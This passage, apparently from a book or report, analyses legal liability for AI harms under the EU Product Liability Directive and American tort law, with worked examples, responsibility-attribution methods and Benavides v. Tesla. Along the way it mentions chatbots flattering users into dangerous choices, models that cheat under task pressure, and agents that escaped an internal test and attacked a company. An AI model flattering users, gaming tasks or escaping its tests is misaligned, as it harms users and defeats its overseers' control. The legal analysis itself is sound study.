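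Judges in the social media cases have disagreed about the same issue. In 2023 a federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, considered the platforms feature by feature and let some product claims continue. Judge Kuhl rejected the product claims in her state-court cases, so the jury in K.G.M.'s trial heard a negligence claim. In July 2025, after *Garcia*, a New York appeals court voted 3–2 to dismiss product claims over a 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo. The plaintiffs had argued that recommendation algorithms were defective because they had shown the gunman racist material. The majority relied on Section 230 and the First Amendment. Section 230 should be less useful to a chatbot's developer, because the developer's own model writes the replies.

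Congress could settle whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat them as products.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules, so the directive does not cover the GPT-4o update.

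Companies revise chatbots many times a year, so courts will have to decide when an updated chatbot counts as a new product. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's guide, points out that a substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring an older product under the new rules. If every large update counts, the old rules will soon stop mattering for chatbots.

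Liability doesn't depend on whether users pay. Article 4 covers products that a business supplies free of charge, and Article 2 exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who shares a small model as a hobby is therefore exempt, but a company that gives away a model to attract customers probably isn't. Januschewsky (2026), a small software maker whom the new law will affect, reaches the same tentative view in *Neue Produkthaftung* about free tools on a company's website.

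The European rules raise a problem similar to the American one with ideas, because under the directive's preamble information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's reply is a poor match for that column, because the chatbot produces the advice itself, while the newspaper only carried advice that a person had written, and because the directive expressly covers software. A developer might still make the comparison, and a court will probably have to decide the point.

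#### Safety that people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Because the test is what people are entitled to expect rather than what they actually expect, an industry can't lower the standard by getting people used to flattery.

Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the needs of the intended users and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The maker of Matthias's robot pet therefore could not defend itself by saying the robot had taught itself to gallop.

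The Court of Justice doesn't share Matthias's doubts about statistics. In a 2015 case about pacemakers, it held that a court can treat every device in a batch with an abnormal risk of failure as defective, without proof that the particular device would have failed. By the same reasoning, a chatbot with an abnormal tendency to endorse dangerous plans could be defective for everyone who uses it, although each claimant would still have to link their injury to that tendency.

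A better version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, but European courts can consider a recall. If a developer withdrew an update that made its model flatter users within days, as OpenAI did, a court could treat the withdrawal as evidence of a defect. American federal courts generally don't let claimants use a later fix to prove a defect.

#### Which companies have to pay

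Suppose a start-up sells a wellness chatbot under its own name, using a model from an American developer, and the chatbot harms a user. Under Article 8 of the European Union's directive, the start-up is liable as the manufacturer. The developer is also liable if its model was a defective component that made the chatbot defective. Because the developer is outside the EU, the user could also sue whoever imported the model into the EU or represents the developer there. A distributor or online marketplace can also be liable in some cases if it fails to identify a supplier within a month of the user's request.

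The start-up can't avoid liability on the grounds that it only put its brand on someone else's technology. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point about companies that sell AI agents under their own names, though they are liable for harm to people but not for money that an agent loses.

A customer who retrains a model can also become a manufacturer if they substantially modify it outside the original maker's control and then supply it to others or put it into service. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the model's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. Someone who downloads a general model and retrains it to act as a therapist has probably modified it substantially. If the original maker sells retraining as a service, it has arguably consented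 to the change, so the modified model may still be within its control.

Under Articles 12 to 14, the injured user can collect the whole sum from any liable company without working out how much each one contributed, and that company can then seek a share from the others. A company can't reduce its liability because an outsider also contributed to the harm, though a court may reduce it if the user was partly at fault. Under Article 15, a company can't use disclaimers in its terms of service to avoid this liability. For an injured person, these rules remove much of the difficulty that Nissenbaum saw in the problem of many hands and in ownership without liability.

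A large manufacturer can't seek compensation from a small supplier of defective software if it has agreed by contract not to. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, noted in June 2026 that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. The German draft did so because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements.

#### Getting at the evidence

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be almost impossible if the developer kept all the evidence. Article 9 therefore lets a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible ask the court to order disclosure. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which helps when the raw evidence is a large volume of training logs.

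A company can't disclose a measurement it never made, so the maker of version E could hand over its approval figures but not a count of flattering replies. Countries may differ on how much work a court can demand. According to Inside Privacy, Denmark's draft allows courts to order new documents compiled from existing information, whereas Finland's covers only how a company presents evidence it already has. A Danish court might therefore obtain a useful summary of stored conversations, though someone would still have to decide which replies count as flattery.

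Article 10 allows courts to presume some of what the claimant can't prove:

- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- The court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- If proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, the court presumes a defect, causation or both, provided the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely.

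The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but they could still change the result for the user whom version E persuaded to stop taking essential medicine. Her negligence claim failed if the reasonable choice was version D. Under the directive, once she has proved that E is defective and that her injury is typical of flattery, the company has to show that D would have given the same bad advice. The company can at least check this by running her conversation through D many times.

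Nobody yet knows how broadly courts will apply the directive's presumptions. Jones Day reports that Sweden interprets them as reversing the burden of proof in practice, although the EU's legislators seem not to have intended that. The directive does not define "obvious malfunction" or "excessive difficulties". A chatbot that tells a user to drink bleach has plainly malfunctioned, but one that warmly supports a bad plan is doing what its training rewarded, so a claimant in the second case would probably need one of the other presumptions.

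Time limits may matter more for hidden harms. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to sue normally ends ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Patients who never learn that they were ranked by a score could easily miss the longer limits.

#### Defects that arrive with an update

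Article 11 of the European Union's directive exempts a manufacturer from liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence is reasonable for a kettle that someone damaged later, but it would be a poor rule for a chatbot that was candid at launch and became flattering months afterwards. The directive therefore removes the defence if the defect comes from software or an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, which for a chatbot on the developer's own servers means as long as people use it.

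A downloaded model is different because the developer can't change the copies on people's computers. The developer may be able to offer a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. It isn't obvious from the text whether being able to offer a corrected version counts as control over the old copies.

### The defect that nobody could have discovered

Article 11 also excuses a maker that proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. One could object that this brings the old excuse back:

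1. Product liability was supposed to make the maker's ignorance irrelevant.
2. The defence excuses makers of products with undiscoverable defects.
3. When nobody chose a harmful behaviour, usually nobody had discovered it before release either.
4. So the defence will excuse makers in the very cases where victims most need strict liability.

Neither maker could use the defence, because it covers only defects that could not have been discovered at the time. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the Court of Justice held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the maker or its industry actually knew. Nobody at the five-version company measured flattery, but researchers know how to measure it. Likewise, anyone with the hospital's records could have compared the health scores with patients' illnesses.

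The cost of testing doesn't count as an excuse under this defence, though it would in negligence. If the chatbot encourages self-harm in one reply out of a million, a test of three million replies has about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one such reply. A judge applying Hand's formula might find that test too expensive to require, but the defence depends only on whether existing knowledge made the discovery possible.

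In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a bottle of mineral water had exploded. The manufacturer argued that no available technique could find every hairline crack. The court rejected this defence because it covered only dangers that nobody could have recognised, and the manufacturer knew that some bottles would have such cracks. Developers know that training on approval can produce flattery and that models under pressure to finish a task may cheat. By the court's reasoning, they can't use this defence just because they missed a particular instance.

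The defence protects the first developer to encounter a new kind of fault, though perhaps only temporarily. The preamble ties the defence to knowledge during the whole time the manufacturer controls the product, so a company that runs its own chatbot has to keep up with research and correct faults as they become discoverable.

The objection still holds in part, because very few companies can train the most powerful models and outsiders often can't examine them closely. Scientific knowledge of such a model's faults therefore depends largely on what its developer chose to study and publish. If all the leading developers avoided an awkward subject, each could later say that the state of knowledge was poor. A judge would presumably not accept this from a company whose own unpublished tests had found the fault. Disclosure might bring those tests to light, but there would be nothing to disclose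 if nobody had done the research.

Legislators can remove the defence, and Finland's draft law does so, in line with its existing rules. Other countries may keep older exceptions or add new ones for particular kinds of products, if they can show that these are in the public interest. A country could try this for companion chatbots, for example, though it would have to notify the European Commission and might have to wait six months. According to Jones Day, Sweden and Germany want to keep the defence because it makes insurance prices predictable and encourages innovation. That argument is reasonable for truly new faults but weak for flattery or biased proxies, where the defence should fail anyway.

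### Which countries are ready

A directive binds companies only through national law, which each of the 27 member states has to pass, in this case by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

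Germany has since joined the countries that are ready. The Bundestag passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989. Austria is late. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October and took comments until 12 November, but the government had not introduced a bill by 4 December.

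If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, someone injured there by a product released after that deadline generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Judges have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay, but both are harder than suing under a national law that implements the directive.

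The finished laws will also differ, even though member states may depart from the directive only where it allows them to. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden propose a less demanding condition than "excessive difficulties", which would make it easier for claimants to benefit from a presumption, but it is unclear whether the directive permits this. A developer could therefore win a case about a chatbot in one country and lose a case about the same chatbot in another, at least until the Court of Justice settles the differences.

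### Three cases after the deadline

The directive's main limits concern the kind of loss. Only natural persons (human beings, not companies) have a right to compensation, and only for the types of damage listed in Article 6.

| Loss | Compensation under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A psychiatric illness that doctors recognise | Yes |
| Wages lost because of that illness | Yes |
| Distress without a recognised medical condition | No |
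| Savings lost on a plan that a chatbot praised | No |
| Private photographs that an agent deleted | Yes |
| A company's files or the cost of repairing its systems | No |
| A lower place in a ranking | No |
| An illness that got worse because of the ranking | Yes |

Each "yes" still depends on proof of a defect and of causation.

#### A flattering chatbot

In 2027, a company releases a new chatbot in Germany after choosing the version with the highest approval. A user with early signs of mania tells it that he no longer needs sleep or his medication. The chatbot congratulates him, and over the next few weeks he develops a severe manic episode that puts him in hospital.

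His injury counts, because Article 6 includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. To prove a defect, he could request the company's test results and compare the chatbot with less flattering versions. People in his condition are foreseeable users of a mass-market chatbot, so the company can't call his use abnormal. The main dispute would be over whether he would have become ill anyway, which is plausible because he was already unwell. The presumption of causation could decide this if experts agreed that such episodes are typical of the harm flattery does to people at risk.

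If the chatbot had only made him overconfident and led him to lose a friend, he would have no claim under the directive. Some national laws may set this limit differently. Inside Privacy notes that the Dutch draft does not expressly require medical recognition of psychological harm.

#### A hacked company

Agents from another developer's product break into a software company, copy its business data and disrupt its servers for three days. The company has no claim under the directive, even if the agents were clearly defective, because it is not a natural person and its property and data serve professional purposes. It would have to sue for negligence or under some other national law, which the directive leaves in place.

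A customer who kept family photographs on the servers could claim if the agents destroyed them, but not if the agents only copied them, because Article 6 covers the destruction or corruption of data and not its theft. She might have a claim for the copying under data protection law.

If the agents had escaped from an internal test, as they did at OpenAI, there would be another obstacle. A maker isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means its first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and it is doubtful whether a developer's own test counts, especially one in California.

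#### A biased care ranking

A hospital buys software that ranks patients for extra care by predicted cost, and the software passes over a woman who is sicker than many it selects. She learns of this a year later, and her health has not changed in that time. She has suffered an injustice but none of the damage listed in Article 6, so she would have to rely on discrimination law.

If her heart disease had become worse in the meantime, she could sue the maker for personal injury. Article 7 would help her because it requires courts to consider whether a product whose purpose is to prevent damage failed to do so, and the software arguably has that purpose, since it is meant to find sick patients before they get worse. She would still need to link her decline to the missed care. The hospital would not be liable under the directive just for using the software, but she might sue it for negligence.

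The biased ranking probably harms more people than the other two products, but most of those people would get no compensation. A small disadvantage spread over thousands of patients rarely produces an injury that any one of them can trace to the software.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered some of these losses. It dealt with claims based on fault, including claims by companies, and would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant had broken a duty of care, the court could, under certain conditions, have presumed that this breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The hacked company and the patient who lost her place in the ranking might both have benefited, provided national law recognised their losses.

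The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally did so on 6 October, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). The proposal would have made fault easier to prove, but claimants would still have had to prove that somebody's carelessness led to behaviour that nobody chose. The withdrawal matters most to people whose damage falls outside Article 6.

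The attack on Hugging Face revived the argument. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI with a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

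The comparison with a charger fits the flattering chatbot, which the product directive already covers. It fits the Hugging Face attack less well, since nobody had sold the agents to anyone. Van Sparrentak also wants a new law to cover testing and development, which would fill that gap. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also connects the renewed debate to harm that agents cause before their commercial release. Kokalari's reply does not address compensation, because the AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and lets regulators fine them, and fines do not cover a victim's losses.

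## Dividing responsibility into shares

When several people or companies have contributed to a harm, a court may have to decide what percentage of the damages each owes, and engineers may want to know how much of the harm came from each change they made. These are different calculations, and neither measures how much anyone is to blame.

### Three changes that look safe alone

In an invented example, three teams at a company each prepare a change to its chatbot. Change A rewards replies that users approve of, B lets the chatbot remember earlier conversations, and C gives it a warmer tone. The company counts a reply as harmful if it endorses a dangerous plan. Its launch gate blocks any change that adds more than 3 harmful replies per 1,000, and each change passes when tested alone. A release manager combines the three and launches the result without testing it. The chatbot now gives 18 more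 harmful replies per 1,000 than before, which is an incident under the company's threshold of 10 or more.

Afterwards the company builds and tests every combination.

| Changes in the model | Extra harmful replies per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| A | 2 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 1 |
| A and B | 8 |
| A and C | 4 |
| B and C | 1 |
| A, B and C | 18 |

Memory is harmless by itself, but once A has made the chatbot seek approval, memory helps it infer what each user wants to hear.

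The simplest measure of a change's contribution is its but-for effect, which is how much lower the harm would have been without it. Without A there would have been 1 extra harmful reply instead of 18, so A's effect is 17. Likewise, B's is 14 and C's is 10. These add up to 41, more than twice the actual harm, because most of the harm needed two or three changes at once and is counted once for each of them. The effects of each change on its own add up to only 3, much less than the actual harm.

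In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way of dividing a total so that the parts always add up. Imagine adding the changes one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and noting how much the harm rises when A joins. It rises by 2 if A comes first (which happens in two orders), by 8 if A follows B alone, by 3 if A follows C alone, and by 17 if A comes last (two orders again). A's Shapley value is the average:

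(2 + 2 + 8 + 3 + 17 + 17) ÷ 6 ≈ 8.17

The values for B and C are about 5.67 and 4.17. The three values add up to 18, so the shares are 45, 31 and 23 percent, which total 99 because of rounding.

These shares are less objective than they look. Only 3 of the 18 harmful replies come from changes acting alone, and the other 15 appear only when changes combine. Shapley's method splits each of these joint effects equally among the changes that produced it. An equal split may be fair, but no experiment could show that it is correct. The shares also depend on what the company measures. If it divides responsibility for the incident instead of for the number of harmful replies, each change gets a third, because the incident happens only when all three are present.

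*Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, proposes measuring each factor's degree of responsibility separately instead of dividing a total. The degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote already matters, so each of those six voters has a degree of 1.

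In the chatbot example, removing any one change brings the rise below 10. N is therefore 0, and A, B and C each have a degree of 1 for the incident.

| Change | Effect alone | But-for effect | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 17 | 8.17 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 14 | 5.67 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 4.17 | 1 |
| Sum | 3 | 41 | 18 | – |

The degree of responsibility can change abruptly when the definition of an incident changes, even if the chatbot behaves the same way. If the company had defined an incident as a rise of 8 or more, A and B would have caused one with or without C, and C's degree would have been 0.

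### Why none of these is a share of blame

The table lists the three teams, each of which did its job and passed the gate, but not the release manager who combined the changes without testing them. Someone who read the Shapley values as blame would assign 45 percent to team A and none to the release manager, the one person who clearly should have acted differently.

One could add a row for the decision to launch without a test. Suppose a test would have kept the old chatbot in place whenever a combination added more than 3 harmful replies. The decision then has a but-for effect of 18, and Shapley's method gives it 5.5 of the 18 replies, or 31 percent. That is about the same as A's new share, while B and C fall to 21 and 17 percent. Adding the row lowers each team's share by roughly 30 percent without any new information about the changes.

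A manager who skips an obvious test is no less at fault when other people have also made mistakes. But when responsibility is divided into shares, each new row would tend to shrink the others, and rows could be added for the engineer who designed a gate that checks one change at a time and the executive who set the deadline.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. A person's degree of blame is their degree of responsibility averaged over the situations that seem possible before they act. In one of their examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Before firing, each had a one in ten chance of being the killer, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

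Degree of blame comes closer to the moral question. If team B had reason to think its change had a 2 percent chance of helping to cause an incident, and a release manager should have known that about one untested combination in five goes wrong, their degrees of blame are 0.02 and 0.2. The probabilities are hard to choose, though. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 based on what the doctor believed, but it may be high based on what the doctor should have known. The formula doesn't determine which basis to use, and this is usually what the two sides in court disagree about.

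Chockler and Halpern also say that their definitions deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had. Both matter here, because the manager could have run a cheap test, and we would judge the manager more harshly if they had skipped it to hide a bad result.

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) notes that the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people allocate responsibility, though they may also be responding to other things. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that allows for our tendency to pick out whatever was abnormal. A failure to test combinations stands out as the cause in a company that otherwise always tests them, but looks like part of the background in one that never does. What seems normal is therefore a poor guide to blame in a company with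 bad habits.

### What it takes to fill in the table

The company needed only seven new versions to complete its table. Ten changes would produce 1,024 combinations, and training each one five times to average out chance would require 5,120 models.

The company can learn a good deal from far fewer versions. To measure the but-for effects of ten changes, it needs only eleven versions, one with all ten changes and ten that each leave out one. The test that would have prevented the incident required only one version, which the company had already built.

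Chance differences between training runs can make even a but-for effect uncertain. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models repeatedly on different parts of a dataset. In a small image classifier, random differences between runs produced 3.4 times as much variance in the outputs as the choice of data did. In two small language models, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39. Such noise could change who counts as a cause in the chatbot example. If the true figure for A and B together was 11 instead of 8, the incident would have happened without C.

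A harmful tendency may also come from particular training examples, but there are too many examples to test by removing them one at a time. *LoRIF* (2026) describes 2,550 training runs of a small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, to measure the effect of leaving out just 50 single examples. Researchers therefore use data attribution, methods that estimate from a trained model which examples influenced a given output.

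Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested data attribution methods by teaching a language model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When each fact appeared in one document, a standard method called TRAK found the right document about 90 percent of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found fewer than 10 percent of them. Changing how the methods score individual words raised success rates by 35 to 72 percentage points.

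That is a large improvement, but an invented fact is easier to trace to training examples than flattery is. A model learns to flatter from thousands of approved replies, none of which matters much alone, and nobody can say in advance which of them a tracing method should find. If a court wanted to know whether the reward for approval had caused the flattery, retraining the model without that reward would provide much better evidence than a list of influential examples.

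Logs take fewer resources, and they are enough for some questions. A record of who combined the changes, what tests they ran and what results they saw would immediately identify the release manager. It can't show what would have happened without change B, but it is the better evidence of fault.

### Finding the agent that failed

Attribution is also difficult when several AI agents work on a task together. One may plan, another search the web and a third write code. The final answer may be wrong because of something that happened twenty steps earlier. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, while an agent can fail silently and carry on.

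Since 2025, researchers have tried to automate the search for the mistake that made a run fail. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined the task and published a benchmark for it called Who&When. A model reads the record of a failed run and must name the agent at fault and the step where the mistake occurred. The benchmark has 184 failed runs by agents based on GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026).

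Two papers from October 2026 give scores for failure attribution. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, built a system that checks how each agent used the information it received. In one case, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the American presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Quincy and Honolulu, and the others passed the mistake on.

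| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Five commercial models, short runs (about 9 steps) | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Five commercial models, long runs (about 29 steps) | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| BLADE, average over five sets of runs | 67% | 58% |
| BLADE, long runs from Who&When | 59% | 31% |

The best systems usually find the right agent, but on long runs they miss the right step more often than they find it. The scores for long runs are also imprecise. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for these runs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that they tested only 28 of them, so one more correct answer would raise a score by 3.6 points. BLADE's average covers 1,228 runs, but the researchers deliberately inserted the mistake in many of them, including the runs that produced its best score for finding the step, 81 percent.

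The scores will probably improve. Stronger models have already come out, and Zheng and colleagues found that small models' internal activity contains more information about the failing step than their answers do. One small model's answers identified the right step in at most 14 percent of short runs, but a simple classifier trained on its internal activity found it in 48 percent.

The task itself has a problem that better scores would not fix. Guo and colleagues, following Who&When, call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and if there are several, they count only the earliest. In the chatbot example, all three changes are decisive. The rule would pick whichever the company had added first, so if another team had finished first, that team would be "at fault" instead. The rule is reasonable for an engineer deciding where to start repairs, but not for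 allocating blame or damages.

The method can also identify only agents and steps in the record. It can never identify the person who designed the team of agents, because that person takes no step in the run. Yet *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites a study of more than 1,600 runs that found poor coordination and poor system design to be as harmful as mistakes by individual models.

### How courts divide a loss

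Courts can divide a loss without a table of combinations. In most American states, a jury gives each party a percentage of the responsibility according to its fault, under a rule called comparative fault. The jury that found against Meta and YouTube in K.G.M.'s case split responsibility 70–30 this way. Jurors consider how carelessly each party behaved as well as how much it contributed, so they could give most of the responsibility to whoever skipped the test.

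How much an injured person can recover depends on another rule as well as the percentages. Suppose changes A, B and C come from three separate suppliers, and a fourth company combines them and launches the chatbot. A user suffers $1 million in damage. The jury assigns 70 percent of the fault to the fourth company, which is bankrupt, and 10 percent to each supplier.

Under joint and several liability, the user can collect the whole $1 million from any one supplier, much as she could from any liable company under the European product directive. That supplier can then demand contribution, which is reimbursement for whatever it paid beyond its own share. It should get at least $100,000 from each of the other two, and in some states they would also have to help cover the bankrupt company's part. Under several-only liability, each supplier owes only $100,000, so the user receives $300,000 of the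 $1 million.

Many states mix the two. California applies joint liability to economic losses, such as medical bills and wages, and several-only liability to pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the user's loss is economic, she can collect all of that plus 30 percent of the remaining $400,000, for a total of $720,000.

Critics of joint liability usually object that a company with 10 percent of the fault may have to pay all the damages, and that lawyers therefore sue whoever has money. Defenders reply that when one of the companies at fault is bankrupt, somebody has to bear its share, and a supplier that was somewhat careless has a weaker claim to be spared than a user who did nothing wrong.

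Hilbert would have courts divide damages by comparative fault and use joint liability when they can't separate the contributions. Joint liability would cover most of the harm in the chatbot example, since 15 of the 18 replies need more than one change.

Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI and Consumer Rights in India* that India's consumer protection law probably covers everyone from the supplier of training data to the company that runs the chatbot, but that it offers no method for dividing liability proportionally among them.

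#### When nobody knows who did it

Sometimes only one party caused the harm and nobody can tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired toward a third, and a shotgun pellet hit him in the eye. The injured man couldn't prove who had fired it. The state's supreme court made each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could show that the pellet wasn't his, because otherwise both would have escaped liability despite being careless.

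The same reasoning could help someone who got dangerous advice from an app that used two carelessly tested models, if the app's owner kept no record of which one answered. This reasoning is unnecessary in the three-change example, because all three changes certainly contributed.

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) extended the idea to a whole industry. Judith Sindell had developed tumours that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills. California's supreme court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug, and each company would pay in proportion to its market share. A company that sold 30 percent of the DES would pay 30 percent of the damages in every case, so over many cases its payments should roughly match the harm it had caused.

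Market-share liability works for DES because every company's DES was equally dangerous, but chatbots differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose two companies each have half the market, and one chatbot flatters users in 5 percent of replies and the other in 22 percent, like versions A and E in the earlier five-version example. Each company would pay half, although the second produced 81 percent of the flattery (22 ÷ 27). Users can also usually tell which chatbot they used. Market shares would make more sense if many companies ran exact copies of one free model, but the injured person might then do better to sue whoever trained it.

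### Benavides v. Tesla

A recent case over a driver-assistance system shows how much money can depend on these rules. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

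In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. The jury valued the losses at $129 million, according to Reuters (2025). The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) attributes $59 million of that to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

| | Whole loss | Tesla's 33% |
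|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Tesla owes | | $242.6 million |

Tesla owes $243 million, the figure in Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025), whose headline is marked as a correction. It is easy to misreport the amount as $329 million by adding $129 million to $200 million, but that total includes McGee's $86.4 million share. McGee was not a defendant and will not pay that share under this verdict. Tesla doesn't have to pay it either, because Florida has largely abolished joint liability. In a state with full joint liability, Tesla would have owed $329 million and could have tried to recover the difference from McGee.

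The 33 percent reflects the jury's comparison of fault, not a measurement of causation. If the jury was right about Tesla, the crash required both McGee's inattention and the car's defects, so each was a but-for cause of the whole crash. Nobody gave the jury a formula for comparing fault.

#### The appeal

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which appears not to have ruled yet.

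Business groups supporting Tesla argue against holding the company liable in the *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). The plaintiffs had argued that the car should have restricted where drivers could use Autopilot, watched the driver with a camera, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. The brief says that these features were not standard in 2019, that McGee was overriding the system by pressing the accelerator, and that no car of that year would have prevented the crash. It calls such liability an "innovation tax" that will lead manufacturers to leave out helpful technology.

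The argument about standard features is weaker than it sounds, because Cadillac had been selling a system with the first two since 2017. The point about the accelerator is stronger, but it mainly supports giving McGee a large share of the fault, which the jury did. The fear for innovation would be more convincing if it concerned Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, but that is less than a fifth of what Tesla owes. The rest is punishment for what the jury saw as conscious disregard of a danger.

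The punitive award is probably more vulnerable, and the division into shares affects it too. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argue that state law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese report based on the news site Electrek. If the limit is based on the 33 percent share the jury assigned to Tesla, it is $127.7 million and would cut the award by about $72 million, but if it is based on the whole loss, it is $387 million and the award would stand.

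### Moving the loss by contract

Companies often agree in advance which of them will pay if something goes wrong. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover another's losses. The supplier of change A might require whoever uses it to reimburse any damages the supplier has to pay.

The indemnity doesn't bind the injured user, who never signed it. She can still collect $1 million from the supplier if the law makes it jointly liable, and the supplier can then claim that amount from the company that combined the changes. If that company has only $200,000 in money and insurance, the supplier still loses $800,000.

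Indemnities can improve safety if they put the loss on the company best placed to prevent it. In the three-change example, this was the company that combined the changes, because only it had the finished chatbot and could have tested it. The suppliers could not have found the problem by testing their own changes more carefully.

The opposite is true when the fault lies inside a supplier's model. If a large developer's standard terms make a small app company pay for hidden faults in the model, the developer has less reason to look for them, and the app company can do little to protect itself except buy insurance.

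Customers' bargaining power can also shift losses onto developers. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised to defend many business customers against copyright claims over their models' output, because customers were reluctant to buy without such a promise. The developers chose the training data, so this puts the loss on the companies best able to prevent it.

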